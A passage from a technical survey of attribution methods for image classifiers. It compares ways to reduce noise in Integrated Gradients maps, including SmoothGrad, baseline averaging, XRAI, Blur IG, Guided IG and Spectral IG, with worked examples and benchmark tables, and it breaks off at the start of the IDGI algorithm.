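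Averaging IG maps over noisy copies of a photograph differs slightly from computing IG for the smoothed network. Each path runs from the unaltered baseline to a noisy photograph, so noise with standard deviation σ at the photograph has a standard deviation of only ασ at point α. The output of Inception-v3 rises mostly in the first 28 per cent of the path, where a noise level of 10 per cent at the photograph is reduced to at most 2.8 per cent. Averaging therefore has the most effect on the saturated segment and the least on the gradients that account for most of the output.

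Smoothing IG also takes a lot of computation. Averaging 50 gradient maps takes 50 gradient evaluations and a single IG map with 200 steps takes 200, but averaging 50 such IG maps takes 50 × 200 = 10,000. On ResNet101, Myana and colleagues measured about 1.6 milliseconds per IG step, which works out to 0.3 seconds for one IG map and 16 seconds for the smoothed version.

They also tested a smaller combination of ten noisy copies with 20 steps each, which takes the same amount of computation as ordinary IG. On all six ImageNet networks it reduced measured noise and lowered max sensitivity to between 28 and 63 per cent of the value for IG. Relative input stability, which corrects for the size of the map, improved on the three transformers but got worse on the three convolutional networks, rising from 30 to 141 on ResNet101. With only ten copies, the map may change from one run to the next unless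 the software reuses the same random noise.

### Signed, absolute and squared averages

The result also depends on whether the software takes absolute values before or after averaging the gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that averaging signed gradients gives the exact gradient of a smoothed model, while averaging their absolute values does not give the gradient of any smoothed model. Taking the absolute value of the average for display does not cause this problem.

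A squared average differs even more, because it equals the square of the signed average plus the variance. Over a wide enough interval, the rippled function's derivative has a signed average of 1 and a variance of 50, so its squared average is 51. Its absolute average is about 6.4. For the plain function f(x) = x, all three averages are 1, although both functions rise by about the same amount between 0 and 1.

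With squared averaging, therefore, the fluctuation that signed averaging removes counts as importance. The map may look less grainy because many samples contribute to each pixel, but the pixels with the most erratic derivatives become brighter. Squared averaging does well on the retraining test ROAR, which is some evidence that these fluctuations are not meaningless.

### How much smoothing is right

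The usual settings still come from the 2017 visual comparison. Myana and colleagues used 10 per cent noise and 50 copies for all their networks, although Smilkov and colleagues had observed that the best noise level depends on the image.

More recent work treats the noise level σ as a trade-off. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, σ balances locality (staying close to the photograph being explained) against stability. Mehrpanah and colleagues formally define their "explanation gap" and measure it for several methods that smooth after training, so one can at least compare how much each method distorts the explanation.

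A simple check is to compare the network's output for the photograph with its average output for the noisy copies, which the software computes anyway. If the network's confidence in its predicted class is 95 per cent for the photograph but averages 60 per cent for the copies, the map explains a function noticeably different from the original network. Similar outputs are less informative, because two functions can have the same value at a point but different gradients there.

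### SmoothGrad in the 2026 comparison

SmoothGrad had the lowest insertion scores in the experiments by Myana and colleagues, but its average IoU was higher than IG's on all six ImageNet networks.

| Network | Insertion, IG | Insertion, SmoothGrad | IoU, IG | IoU, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.395 | 0.183 | 0.078 | 0.129 |
| EfficientNet | 0.359 | 0.252 | 0.064 | 0.101 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.169 | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.136 |
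| ViT-Base | 0.535 | 0.367 | 0.054 | 0.115 |
| EVA-02 | 0.561 | 0.385 | 0.053 | 0.104 |
| DeiT3 | 0.644 | 0.429 | 0.021 | 0.030 |

The same pattern appeared in five networks that recognise cat and dog breeds, so it is unlikely to be specific to one dataset.

A small example shows how both results can hold. An image has four object pixels and four background pixels, and the network's confidence reaches 1 as soon as one particular object pixel, a, is inserted. The first map, from the earlier example of fixed cut-offs, assigns 1 to a, 0.03 to the other object pixels and 0 to the background. Its average IoU is only 0.25, but its insertion score is 0.94 because a comes first. The second map assigns 0.97 to a, 1 to the other object pixels and 0 to the background. It outlines the object better, with an IoU of 1, but its insertion score is only 0.56 because it ranks a, the most important pixel, fourth.

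Like the second map, real SmoothGrad maps have values spread over more grey levels than IG maps on all six networks, so more pixels pass the fixed cut-offs. Part of the gain in IoU may come from this wider spread rather than from a better ranking of the pixels.

The insertion test may also favour IG. If the test starts from a black image, as in the version by Yang and colleagues, copying a black pixel from the photograph changes nothing. IG with a black baseline gives that pixel zero attribution, so the test inserts it late. A gradient map can rank the same pixel near the top, which wastes an early step.

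Myana and colleagues do not state whether their SmoothGrad scores come from gradients or IG maps, but they list SmoothGrad combined with IG separately, which suggests gradients. If so, SmoothGrad both adds smoothing and drops IG's integral. The comparison has no row for unsmoothed gradients and no insertion scores for smoothed IG maps, so it cannot show which change lowered the score.

The tests on artificial birds suggest that SmoothGrad does better with whole parts than with single pixels. Its correctness score was higher than IG's on VGG16 (0.709 against 0.670) and ViT-B (0.780 against 0.650), but lower on ResNet-50 (0.545 against 0.590). Unlike IoU, this score depends on the network's responses, so SmoothGrad's advantage on two of the networks does not come only from outlining objects.

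### Averaging over baselines

Averaging IG maps from several baselines addresses the blind spot that any single baseline creates. *XRAI* uses one black and one white baseline, which doubles the number of gradient evaluations to 400, at 200 steps per baseline. In its example, IG with only a black baseline leaves the centre of a black beetle unmarked, while IG with both baselines marks it.

The paper justifies this choice by arguing that an intensity x between 0 and 1 is x away from black and 1 − x away from white, so the two distances always add up to 1 and every pixel has an equal chance of receiving attribution. But integrated gradients multiplies by the signed differences, x and x − 1, which have opposite signs. For a linear function with weight w, the black baseline gives wx and the white one gives w(x − 1). Their average is w(x − 0.5), so a mid-grey pixel gets zero, as it would with a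 single grey baseline. In a real network the gradients on the two paths differ, so the cancellation is usually incomplete, but averaging can still hide evidence in mid-grey areas.

Random baselines avoid a fixed blind spot but add noise. If each baseline intensity is a random number between 0 and 1, the attribution in the linear example has a standard deviation of 0.29w with one baseline and 0.14w when averaged over four. Reducing it to 0.03w takes about 100 baselines, or 20,000 gradient evaluations.

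In the experiments in *XRAI*, the AIC score of IG on ResNet-50 rose from 0.527 with a black baseline to 0.579 with black and white together and 0.636 with four random images. On Inception, the score was 0.634 with black and white and 0.638 with the random images. The random baselines did not improve object localization. Their ROC-AUC was 0.709, compared with 0.710 for black and 0.729 for black and white.

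#### Expected Gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, use training images as baselines. Their method, Expected Gradients, is the average IG map over the training data D:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

The expectation E is over baselines x′ from D and values of α between 0 and 1. Each sample draws one training image and one point on the path, so each gradient contributes to both averages. A hundred baselines then require 100 gradient evaluations instead of 20,000. The paper uses 100 for its own maps.

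With enough samples, the attributions add up to the output for the photograph minus the average output over the training images, so the map explains why this photograph scores higher than a typical one. For a linear function, each attribution is the weight times the difference between the pixel and its average in the training data, so pixels with average intensity now receive no attribution. The images along the path are blends of two photographs instead of darkened photographs, but they also differ from the images the network was trained on, in another way.

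Erion and colleagues compared the method with IG on 18 benchmarks with synthetic data, and it did better on 17, typically by about 2 per cent. Their significance test treats the benchmarks as independent, although many differ only in how they fill in the hidden features. The data were not images, so the result provides little evidence about speckle.

Their main purpose was to improve training. Because a single sample per training image is enough, they could penalise a network whenever neighbouring pixels had different attributions. The resulting maps were smoother without averaging over noisy copies, and the network was more robust to noisy images. But training the network this way also lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93 to 85 per cent.

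#### Choosing which baselines to average

An average over every available baseline may include unsuitable ones. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) argues that equal weights dilute useful signals, and it weights each baseline by how informative its gradients are for the given image. Evaluating this method risks circularity, because a weighting that favors one kind of map will tend to do well on metrics that favor the same kind.

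Knowledge of the subject can give a better reason for choosing a baseline. *FRInGe* (2026) cites work in particle physics by Bardhan and colleagues, who averaged over background events, which are collisions without the signal of interest. This gave more meaningful attributions than a baseline of zeros. Such a baseline is harder to find for photographs, because no image represents the absence of a bird, for example, as clearly as a background event represents the absence of a signal.

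### Averaging within regions

*XRAI* averages over neighbouring pixels. It turns an IG map into a ranking of regions:

1. Divide the photograph into segments of similar colour, six times, from fine to coarse. Discard segments of fewer than 20 pixels.
2. Widen each segment by 5 pixels, so that it includes the edges around it.
3. Compute an IG map with black and white baselines.
4. For each segment, add up the attributions of the pixels not yet selected and divide by their number.
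5. Select the segment with the highest average, and repeat from step 4 until the selection covers the image or no segments remain.

The segments overlap, so the method can build an object from pieces of different sizes and depends less on any one way of dividing the image. The segmentation needs no gradients, so the only gradient computation is for the two IG maps.

Averaging attributions over a region removes noise that cancels within that region. For example, a bird segment might have attributions of +3 on half its pixels and −2 on the other half, while a background segment has +4 on half and −4 on the other half. Ranking individual pixels puts the background first because its +4 pixels have the highest attributions. XRAI ranks the bird first because the segment averages are 0.5 for the bird and 0 for the background.

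*XRAI* supports this with simulated functions of two pixels that peak at one point and take random values elsewhere. Both pixels are equally important at the peak, but IG sometimes gave one of them zero, although their attributions always summed to 1. However, completeness guaranteed that sum because the two pixels were the entire input. The sum over one region of a photograph isn't guaranteed, because interactions with pixels outside the region can shift attribution across its boundary. In the earlier example where a saturated segment added +3.5 to one pixel and −3.5 to another, the two amounts cancel only if both pixels lie in the same region.

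With the same baselines, XRAI scored much higher than IG, with an AIC of 0.728 against 0.579 on ResNet-50 and a ROC-AUC of 0.836 against 0.729. Some of this gain may have little to do with better attributions, because compact maps tend to score higher on AIC and the segments follow the outlines in the photograph regardless of the network. Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps from a convolutional layer, had almost the same AIC as XRAI (0.727) and a slightly higher SIC (0.760 against 0.749). The comparison includes a random ranking of pixels but not a random ranking of segments, which would show how much the segmentation achieves by itself.

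Averaging over regions can also erase evidence that covers only a few pixels. A lesion of ten pixels is too small to form its own segment. If each of its pixels has an attribution of 10 and the other 490 pixels in its segment have zero, the segment's average is 0.2, and it ranks below a segment with 0.3 everywhere. If a lesion has a positive rim and a negative interior, its attributions may cancel out completely.

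*Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) used XRAI to explain a model's predictions of whether people would tap an element on a phone screen. It likewise warns that regions may leave out important details that IG shows at a finer scale. It adds that the heatmaps take practice to read, since a highlighted region need not be tappable itself. For example, the text next to a button can make the model classify the button as tappable.

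## Reducing noise by changing the integration path

Another way to reduce noise is to compute a single map along a different path from the baseline to the photograph. Every path satisfies completeness, because the total change in output depends only on the images at the two ends. But when pixels interact, different paths divide that change among the pixels differently.

For two pixels, x and y, Green's theorem gives the exact difference. Draw each path in a square with x on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical axis. If one path runs above another, then

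Aₓ(upper) − Aₓ(lower) = ∬ ∂²F/∂x∂y dx dy

where the integral covers the area between the two paths. By completeness, the attribution of y changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The mixed second derivative measures how much raising one pixel changes the effect of the other. It is zero for 3a + 4b, which is why the path made no difference there.

For f(x, y) = x²y, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), both pixels equal α along the straight line. The derivatives are therefore 2α² for x and α² for y, and IG gives 2/3 to x and 1/3 to y. If the path raises y to 1 before moving x, then y receives 0, because f stays at 0 while x is 0, and x receives 1. The opposite order gives 0 to x and 1 to y. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives ½ to each.

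Each pixel in this function increases the other's effect on the output, so their joint effect is attributed to the pixel that changes last. If two pixels can replace each other, the mixed derivative is negative and the shared effect is attributed to the pixel that changes first. Changing the path can therefore change which pixels rank highest even when there is no noise to remove.

### Blur IG: from a blurred image to a sharp one

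Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, start from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and sharpen it gradually. Write L(t) for the photograph after Gaussian blurring at scale t. The attribution of pixel i is

Aᵢ = ∫ ∂F(L)/∂Lᵢ × ∂Lᵢ/∂t dt

with t running from its largest value down to 0. Gaussian blurring follows the equation for the spread of heat, so the second factor depends on how much a pixel differs from its immediate neighbours. At heavy blur, this difference picks out large shapes. At light blur, it picks out edges and texture.

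Blur IG can therefore show which scale of detail contributes most to a prediction. In an Inception-ResNet-v2 network, most of the attribution for "steel arch bridge" accumulated as the blur radius σ fell from 6 to 3 pixels. For "maltese dog", most of it accumulated as σ fell from 3 to 0, which fits the idea that telling dog breeds apart requires fine detail.

The argument for this path comes from scale-space theory, which studies images at different levels of blur. An explanation attributes a change in output to the removal of a feature, so it can mislead if the altered images also contain new features. Under Gaussian blurring, a peak in brightness never becomes brighter and a dip never becomes darker. Among blurs that treat all directions and scales alike and vary continuously with scale, only the Gaussian has this property. Xu and colleagues conclude that blurring only destroys features,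 although in two-dimensional images, blurring a narrow bright ridge can create a new peak. By contrast, mixing the photograph with a random baseline adds the baseline's own peaks and dips, which they blame for spurious marks around a starfish in an IG map.

This guarantee covers the image but not the network's response to it. A blurred lemon has less detail than a sharp one, but the network may still label it "ping-pong ball". To test whether the intermediate images are natural, Xu and colleagues recorded the last wrong label on each path before the network settled on the right one, using 50 photographs from each of 100 classes. They measured the distance between the two labels in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. The average distance was 8.59 for Blur IG and 9.17 for IG with a random baseline, a small but statistically reliable difference.

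IG with a black baseline gives no attribution to black pixels. Blur IG can, because a black stripe on a bright wing becomes brighter when blurred. However, Blur IG is biased towards shape. On a photograph of a baboon, its map emphasises the outline of the head and limbs, while IG with a greyscale copy as the baseline emphasises the pink face. "Attribution in Scale and Space", which introduced Blur IG, also says that the method needs no baseline. But someone still has to choose the maximum blur, which later comparisons set to σ = 35 pixels, and the attributions leave out whatever the network already recognises at that blur.

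For a container that the network classified as "eggnog", Blur IG marked the packaging label, while IG and Grad-CAM marked the top of the container. The network classified similar containers without the packaging label as "water jug", so the label does seem to have influenced the "eggnog" classification.

The measured gains in localization were modest. On 9,684 ImageNet photographs with boxes drawn around the objects, ROC-AUC rose from 0.710 for IG with a black baseline to 0.738. On 141 retinal scans, it rose from 0.828 to 0.831, while the F1 score fell from 0.307 to 0.293.

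In the experiments by Myana and colleagues, Blur IG was more stable than IG on all six ImageNet networks, with relative input stability 2.3 to 11.5 times as good. The blurring path probably explains part of this improvement. Blurring with σ = 3 shrinks independent pixel noise to about 9 per cent of its original size, so a photograph and a noisy copy of it produce nearly the same images along much of the path. Blur IG's insertion score was higher than IG's on three networks and lower on the other three.

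### Guided IG: moving the least sensitive pixels first

Blur IG follows the same path whichever network it explains. Guided IG adapts the path to the network, in order to avoid the large sideways gradients that build up along the straight line. Ideally, it would find the path that minimises ℓ, the sum of all absolute contributions. That would require knowing the network's output for every possible image, so Kapishnikov and colleagues use a greedy rule instead:

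1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Among the pixels that have not reached their final values, select the 10 per cent with the smallest absolute derivatives.
3. Move the selected pixels towards their final values until the step has covered its share of the total distance. If they arrive too soon, select the next 10 per cent with the same gradient.
4. Multiply each pixel's movement by its derivative, add the product to its attribution, and return to the first step until the photograph is complete.

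The path is meant to change each pixel while its derivative is small, so that the pixel contributes little unless a larger contribution is unavoidable. No pixel moves away from its final value, so the absolute changes in pixel values add up to the same total as on the straight line. The path can still be up to √N times as long in Euclidean distance, where N is the number of inputs.

Guided IG needs about as many gradients as IG. IG can process many points on its path at once, but Guided IG has to compute its gradients one after another, because each gradient determines the next image. Guided IG can match IG's speed only by processing several photographs in parallel.

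#### What the rule does to x²y

At (0, 0), both derivatives of x²y are zero. Guided IG moves pixels with equal derivatives together, so with 200 steps the first step leads to (0.005, 0.005). There the derivative with respect to y is half that with respect to x, so y moves to 1 first while x stays at 0.005. The attribution of y is about 0.000025. Then x moves to 1, and its attribution is almost the entire output of 1.

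This result depends on how the software handles ties. If it moved x alone at the start, the derivative with respect to x would stay at zero, x would reach 1 before y moved, and y would receive all the attribution. This sensitivity is consistent with the differences that Singhi and Kumari saw between maps computed on a GPU and on a CPU.

Neither result follows from the noise objective. As long as x and y only increase, every contribution is positive and ℓ equals 1, its minimum. The straight line, which gives 2/3 and 1/3, therefore scores the same on this measure as the path that gives y almost nothing. Yet setting y back to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0, as would setting x back to 0.

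#### Axioms and anchors

Guided IG satisfies completeness, both sensitivity axioms and implementation invariance. Kapishnikov and colleagues also prove that it treats symmetric pixels equally for any given network, which requires tied pixels to move together.

Guided IG does not satisfy linearity, because its path depends on the function. When x²y and 5y are computed separately, their attributions sum to about 1 for x and 5 for y. When they are added into one function, the derivative with respect to y is at least 5, so x moves first and receives 0, while y receives 6. Adding a term that does not contain x therefore removes all of x's attribution, whereas IG gives x 2/3 with or without that term.

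To keep the path from straying too far into unfamiliar images, Kapishnikov and colleagues place anchors at equal intervals on the straight line and apply Guided IG separately between neighbouring anchors. The path returns to the straight line at every anchor. For x²y, one anchor in the middle raises the attribution of y from almost 0 to 0.125, and twenty anchors raise it to 0.31, close to the 0.33 that IG gives. More anchors keep the images closer to the straight line but bring back the gradients that the method is supposed to avoid.

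### The evidence from 2021

Kapishnikov and colleagues first tried Guided IG on the closed-path test, where they expect every pixel's total to be zero. Over 10,000 closed paths on MobileNet, the mean squared total per pixel fell by a factor of about five, from 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ for IG to 7.3 × 10⁻⁸ for Guided IG. It fell by a factor of about four on Inception and ResNet.

Smaller attributions score better on this test. A method that divided each change in output equally among all pixels would get a perfect score of zero, because the changes around a closed path add up to zero. The result shows that Guided IG's attributions around a closed path are smaller, but they could be smaller without ranking the pixels any better.

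They also compared the maps with regions that human annotators had marked. The table gives the ROC-AUC with a black baseline.

| Method | ImageNet, Inception | Open Images, ResNet | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided IG without anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG with 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| SmoothGrad with IG | 0.773 | 0.662 | 0.637 |
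| SmoothGrad with Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.795 | 0.685 | 0.645 |

On photographs, Guided IG scored higher than IG, but averaging IG over noisy copies of each image (SmoothGrad) scored higher still. Combining SmoothGrad with Guided IG without anchors scored only 0.776 on Inception. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest that the two methods probably reduce the same noise.

On the retinal scans, Guided IG without anchors scored below 0.643, the score of an edge detector that ignores the network. With two random baselines, its score fell to 0.510, about chance level. Adding anchors fixed the problem completely, which suggests that the unrestricted path had caused it. The number of anchors matters, however, since the best setting for photographs was the worst for retinal scans. Kapishnikov and colleagues recommend 20 anchors as a reasonable default.

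SIC evaluates saliency maps using the classifier's confidence instead of human outlines. On Open Images, Guided IG without anchors had a lower SIC score than IG (0.634 versus 0.694), although it agreed better with the outlines. With 40 anchors, it scored 0.734.

### Later comparisons

Myana and colleagues published much less favourable results in 2026, using 200 steps and a black baseline for both methods. Higher scores are better for AIC and insertion, while lower scores are better for deletion.

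| Network | AIC, IG | AIC, Guided IG | Deletion, IG | Deletion, Guided IG | Insertion, IG | Insertion, Guided IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.684 | 0.550 | 0.388 | 0.577 | 0.395 | 0.381 |
| EfficientNet | 0.788 | 0.706 | 0.477 | 0.560 | 0.359 | 0.382 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.602 | 0.584 | 0.467 | 0.563 | 0.169 | 0.356 |
| ViT-Base | 0.815 | 0.683 | 0.649 | 0.795 | 0.535 | 0.493 |
| EVA-02 | 0.874 | 0.805 | 0.726 | 0.841 | 0.561 | 0.552 |
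| DeiT3 | 0.851 | 0.721 | 0.679 | 0.784 | 0.644 | 0.598 |

Guided IG is worse than IG on AIC, deletion and average IoU for all six networks. The noise variance measured with the speckle filter is 3 to 32 times smaller for Guided IG, but this measure depends on the size of the attributions. Relative input stability, which corrects for size, is worse for Guided IG on four of the six networks.

Myana and colleagues argue that steering away from large gradients discards useful signal along with the noise. Redundant evidence shows how this could happen. Let x and y be two object pixels, either of which is enough for the classifier, and let c be a background pixel with a weak effect:

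F = min(1, 1.1x + y) + 0.1c

From a black baseline, Guided IG changes c first, because c has the smallest derivative, and attributes 0.1 to it. It then changes y, which receives the full 1. The output is saturated by the time x changes, so x receives 0. IG attributes 0.52 to x, 0.48 to y and 0.1 to c.

A deletion test that follows the ranking from Guided IG removes y, then c, then x. The output stays at 1 or above until the last step. With the ranking from IG, the test removes both object pixels first and the output drops to 0.1 after two steps. The deletion score is 0.88 for Guided IG and 0.58 for IG. Photographs contain a lot of redundant evidence, since neighbouring pixels are similar and an animal usually shows more than one recognisable part. No one has tested whether this effect is large enough to explain the results in the table.

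The intermediate images may also contribute to the noise, because they mix pixels at their final values with black ones and are unlike the images the network was trained on. The network's derivatives at these images determine which pixels change next, so errors early in the path can affect the rest of it.

A second comparison, in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. It reports DiffID, which is the insertion score minus the deletion score. On ImageNet, Guided IG had a higher DiffID than IG on all three networks tested, for example 0.303 against 0.192 on InceptionV3, and better deletion scores on all three. On photographs of pets and flowers, Guided IG beat IG in three of six cases.

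Both groups used 200 steps and a black baseline, so other differences must explain the conflict. Kim and colleagues tested older convolutional networks. IG's scores on ImageNet lie between 0.07 and 0.12 in one paper and between 0.39 and 0.73 in the other, so the deletion procedures also seem to differ considerably. The evidence does not support a general claim that Guided IG is more or less faithful than IG.

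### Spectral IG: from coarse patterns to fine ones

Kim and colleagues propose Spectral IG, which builds its path from the photograph alone, as Blur IG does, but starts from an ordinary baseline such as a black image. It adds the strongest patterns in the photograph first and the weakest last. The researchers reason that the straight-line path introduces fine texture from the first step, and that networks respond erratically to fine texture before an object is recognisable.

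#### Building the path

For each colour channel, the difference between photograph and baseline is a matrix Δ, with one number per pixel. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes this matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each pattern, u is a column of numbers and v is a row, and the value at a pixel is the product of one entry from each. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … give the strength of each pattern. Keeping only the first k patterns approximates Δ with the smallest squared error of any sum of k such patterns.

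For a four-pixel photograph with three white pixels (1) and a black one (0) at the bottom right, the singular values are 1.62 and 0.62. The first pattern has values of 1.17 at the top left, 0.72 at the two neighbouring pixels and 0.45 at the bottom right. The second pattern changes these values by −0.17, +0.28 and −0.45. The black pixel therefore brightens and then darkens again, so it can receive an attribution even with a black baseline, where IG would give it zero. The top left pixel is briefly brighter than white, which is impossible in a real photograph.

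Adding whole patterns at once would make the path jump, so each pattern grows gradually. Pattern i starts at the point

sᵢ = (1 − ω)(1 − σᵢ/σ₁)

on the path and reaches full strength at sᵢ + ω. The overlap ω controls how far these intervals coincide. With ω = 0.4, the setting Kim and colleagues use, and singular values of 10, 5 and 1, the patterns grow over the intervals 0 to 0.4, 0.3 to 0.7, and 0.54 to 0.94. With ω = 1 all patterns grow together, which gives the straight line of IG.

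The extra computation is small. A map took 1.21 seconds on average, compared with 1.05 seconds for IG and about 12 seconds for SAMP, which searches for a path that concentrates attribution on few pixels.

#### Results

The table shows DiffID on ImageNet, where higher is better.

| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
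| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

Spectral IG had the highest DiffID of ten methods in seven of nine combinations of dataset and network. The two exceptions were on ResNet18, where Blur IG scored higher for pets, and both SAMP and Blur IG scored higher for flowers. Spectral IG's lead for flowers with VGG16 was 0.0006.

Other tests gave similar results. In the ROAR retraining test on CIFAR-10, removing the half of the pixels that Spectral IG ranked highest reduced accuracy to about 30 per cent, lower than for any other method. However, ROAR appears to favour smooth maps. On ROAD, which fills in the removed pixels, Spectral IG beat Blur IG on all three networks, by 0.008 to 0.024. Spectral IG's highest-ranked pixel fell on the object in 67 per cent of photographs, compared with 65 per cent for Blur IG.

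To find out which part of the method helps, Kim and colleagues also replaced SVD with three other ways to order an image from coarse to fine and averaged DiffID over all nine combinations. SVD scored 0.405, a Laplacian pyramid 0.351, wavelets 0.335 and a cosine transform 0.273. They conclude that a coarse-to-fine order is not enough and that SVD's ability to adapt to each photograph also matters.

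Scores are similar when the overlap ω is between 0.3 and 0.5, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered DiffID in eight of the nine combinations, in one case from 0.518 to 0.363. Kim and colleagues suggest that the path becomes too similar to the straight line. A possible, more specific explanation is that when ω exceeds 0.5, the weakest patterns start before the strongest is complete, because the formula starts the weakest at 1 − ω and completes the strongest at ω.

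#### Limits

Much of the advantage over IG depends on the black baseline. Kim and colleagues repeated the test with two other baselines, using ResNet18 on 500 ImageNet photographs. With the black baseline, IG scored 0.156 and Spectral IG 0.345. With a blurred copy of the photograph, IG rose to 0.304 and Spectral IG fell to 0.314. With the average colour, Guided IG scored 0.332, slightly above Spectral IG's 0.325. A user who can choose a better baseline may therefore gain little from changing the path as well. Spectral IG's advantage is that its score varied least across the three baselines.

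The choice of which output to explain matters about as much. Explaining the raw class score instead of the probability lowered Spectral IG's DiffID by 0.129 on average but did not change the ranking of the methods.

The order in which SVD adds a shape also depends on the shape's direction. A horizontal white line of 100 pixels on black is a single pattern with a singular value of 10. A diagonal line of 100 pixels needs 100 patterns with a singular value of 1 each, so in a larger picture it would appear much later, along with the fine texture. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that SVD separates an image by variance, not frequency, and that its match with coarse and fine detail is an observation about natural images.

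When a photograph is rotated by 90 degrees or reflected, its Spectral IG map provably rotates or reflects with it, provided the network's output stays the same. This property differs from IG's symmetry axiom, which Spectral IG can violate. Suppose a network multiplies the top two pixels of the four-pixel photograph. Both are white and swapping them doesn't change the product, so IG gives each ½. If the second pattern starts only after the first is complete, Spectral IG gives 0.28 to the left pixel and 0.72 to the right one. Xu and colleagues argue that the axiom makes little sense for images because it ignores where pixels lie. In this example, however, the unequal attributions come entirely from how the photograph is decomposed, not from the network.

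The path is mathematically optimal in how well each intermediate image approximates the photograph. Kim and colleagues state that this does not make the attributions faithful, and they rely on their experiments to support the claim of faithfulness.

### Paths through realistic images

Other methods try to keep every image on the path realistic. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2023) builds on the idea that natural images form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all images. Across five datasets, including chest X-rays and retinal scans, the researchers found that attribution maps tend to look more meaningful to people the more closely they follow the directions along this surface.

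*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) builds a path along such a surface. A generative network learns to compress images into short lists of numbers and to rebuild them. The path through the space of compressed images is a geodesic, the shortest route between two points on a curved surface. The paper reports maps that are clearer and harder to manipulate with small, deliberate changes to the photograph.

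In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, however, Manifold IG's DiffID on ImageNet was almost the same as IG's, at 0.160 against 0.159 on ResNet18 and 0.235 against 0.240 on VGG16. This may be because gradients can be unrealistic even along a realistic path. In the earlier example of two pixels that are equal in every natural image, the function 6a − 5b gives attributions of 6 and −5. The straight line from black to white keeps the two pixels equal, so it never leaves the surface of natural images. The large opposite attributions come from the part of the gradient perpendicular to that surface, which a path along the surface does not remove.

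Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) combine this approach with Guided IG in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*. They point out that Guided IG's intermediate images depart from natural images, and they build the path in the compressed space of a pre-trained generative network instead.

Denoising Diffusion Path, which Lei and colleagues published in 2024, gets its intermediate images from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. Like the other generative methods, it makes the explanation depend on a second network. For example, if that network has learned little about lesions, its images may omit them until late in the path, regardless of how the classifier uses them.

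### Paths that follow the network's output

Geodesic IG also uses shortest routes, but its measure of distance depends on the network being explained. In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) derive this measure from the network's derivatives, so regions where the output changes quickly count as long. The shortest route then goes around a steep hill in the output instead of over it. Finding the exact route takes too much computation, so they approximate it, linking nearby data points for small networks and using an optimisation method for larger ones.

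They also propose a stricter form of completeness, in which the contributions of different features cannot cancel one another, and prove that a path satisfies it under their measure exactly when the path is a geodesic. Guided IG has a similar aim, since its noise measure ℓ is lowest when nothing cancels. However, some cancellation does not depend on the path. The gradient of 5a − 5b is constant, so every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) attributes +5 to a and −5 to b. These attributions are correct for a network that compares two pixels.

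Adversarial Gradient Integration, which Pan, Li and Zhu introduced in 2021, replaces the fixed baseline with adversarial examples, which are altered copies of the photograph that the network assigns to other classes. Its paths connect the photograph to these examples and follow the direction in which the output changes fastest. The resulting map explains which small changes would make the network choose a different class, rather than which pixels raised the output above that of a black image.

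Kim and colleagues' scores for the method vary widely. On ImageNet, its DiffID was close to IG's, at 0.164 with ResNet18, but on the flowers dataset with the same network it scored 0.014 and IG scored 0.177. They ran the method for 15 iterations, as in its official software, and most other methods for 200 steps.

SIGMA, a more recent method, also avoids a baseline. According to *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, it tries random changes to the image to find the features that make the network's confidence drop sharply when altered, and it follows the boundary between classes.

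### Paths for language models

Language models turn each word into a list of numbers, and IG can move these numbers from a baseline to their values for the actual sentence. A point halfway along the path corresponds to no real words, so unfamiliar inputs are at least as serious a problem for text as for darkened photographs.

Sequential Integrated Gradients, which Enguehard proposed in 2023, gives each word its own path, moving only that word from the baseline and keeping the others at their actual values, so the rest of the sentence stays readable. However, the method loses completeness across the sentence, meaning that the attributions may not add up to the total change in the output. For x²y, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), it attributes 1 to x and 1 to y, because each is necessary when the other is present. These attributions sum to 2, but the output rises by only 1.

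The benefits of coarse-to-fine paths do not seem to extend to text. Kim and colleagues applied Spectral IG to four combinations of language model and dataset, with 500 examples each. At ω = 0.4, the setting that worked for images, it scored below IG on three of them. It came close to IG only when the overlap was so large that the path was almost straight. The strongest patterns in a photograph often correspond to its large shapes, but those in a table of word vectors need not correspond to the general meaning of the sentence.

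## Integrating along the gradient direction: the IDGI method and its argument

At each step, a path method multiplies each pixel's derivative by the change in that pixel's value. Changing the path, as Guided IG and Spectral IG do, changes both factors. Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the path but doesn't multiply by the change in pixel value. Instead, it distributes the change in the model's output at each step among all pixels in proportion to their squared derivatives.

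### The algorithm

IDGI starts from the points of an existing path, which can come from IG, Guided IG or Blur IG. Every attribution begins at zero. For each step from xⱼ to xⱼ₊₁, the method does the following:

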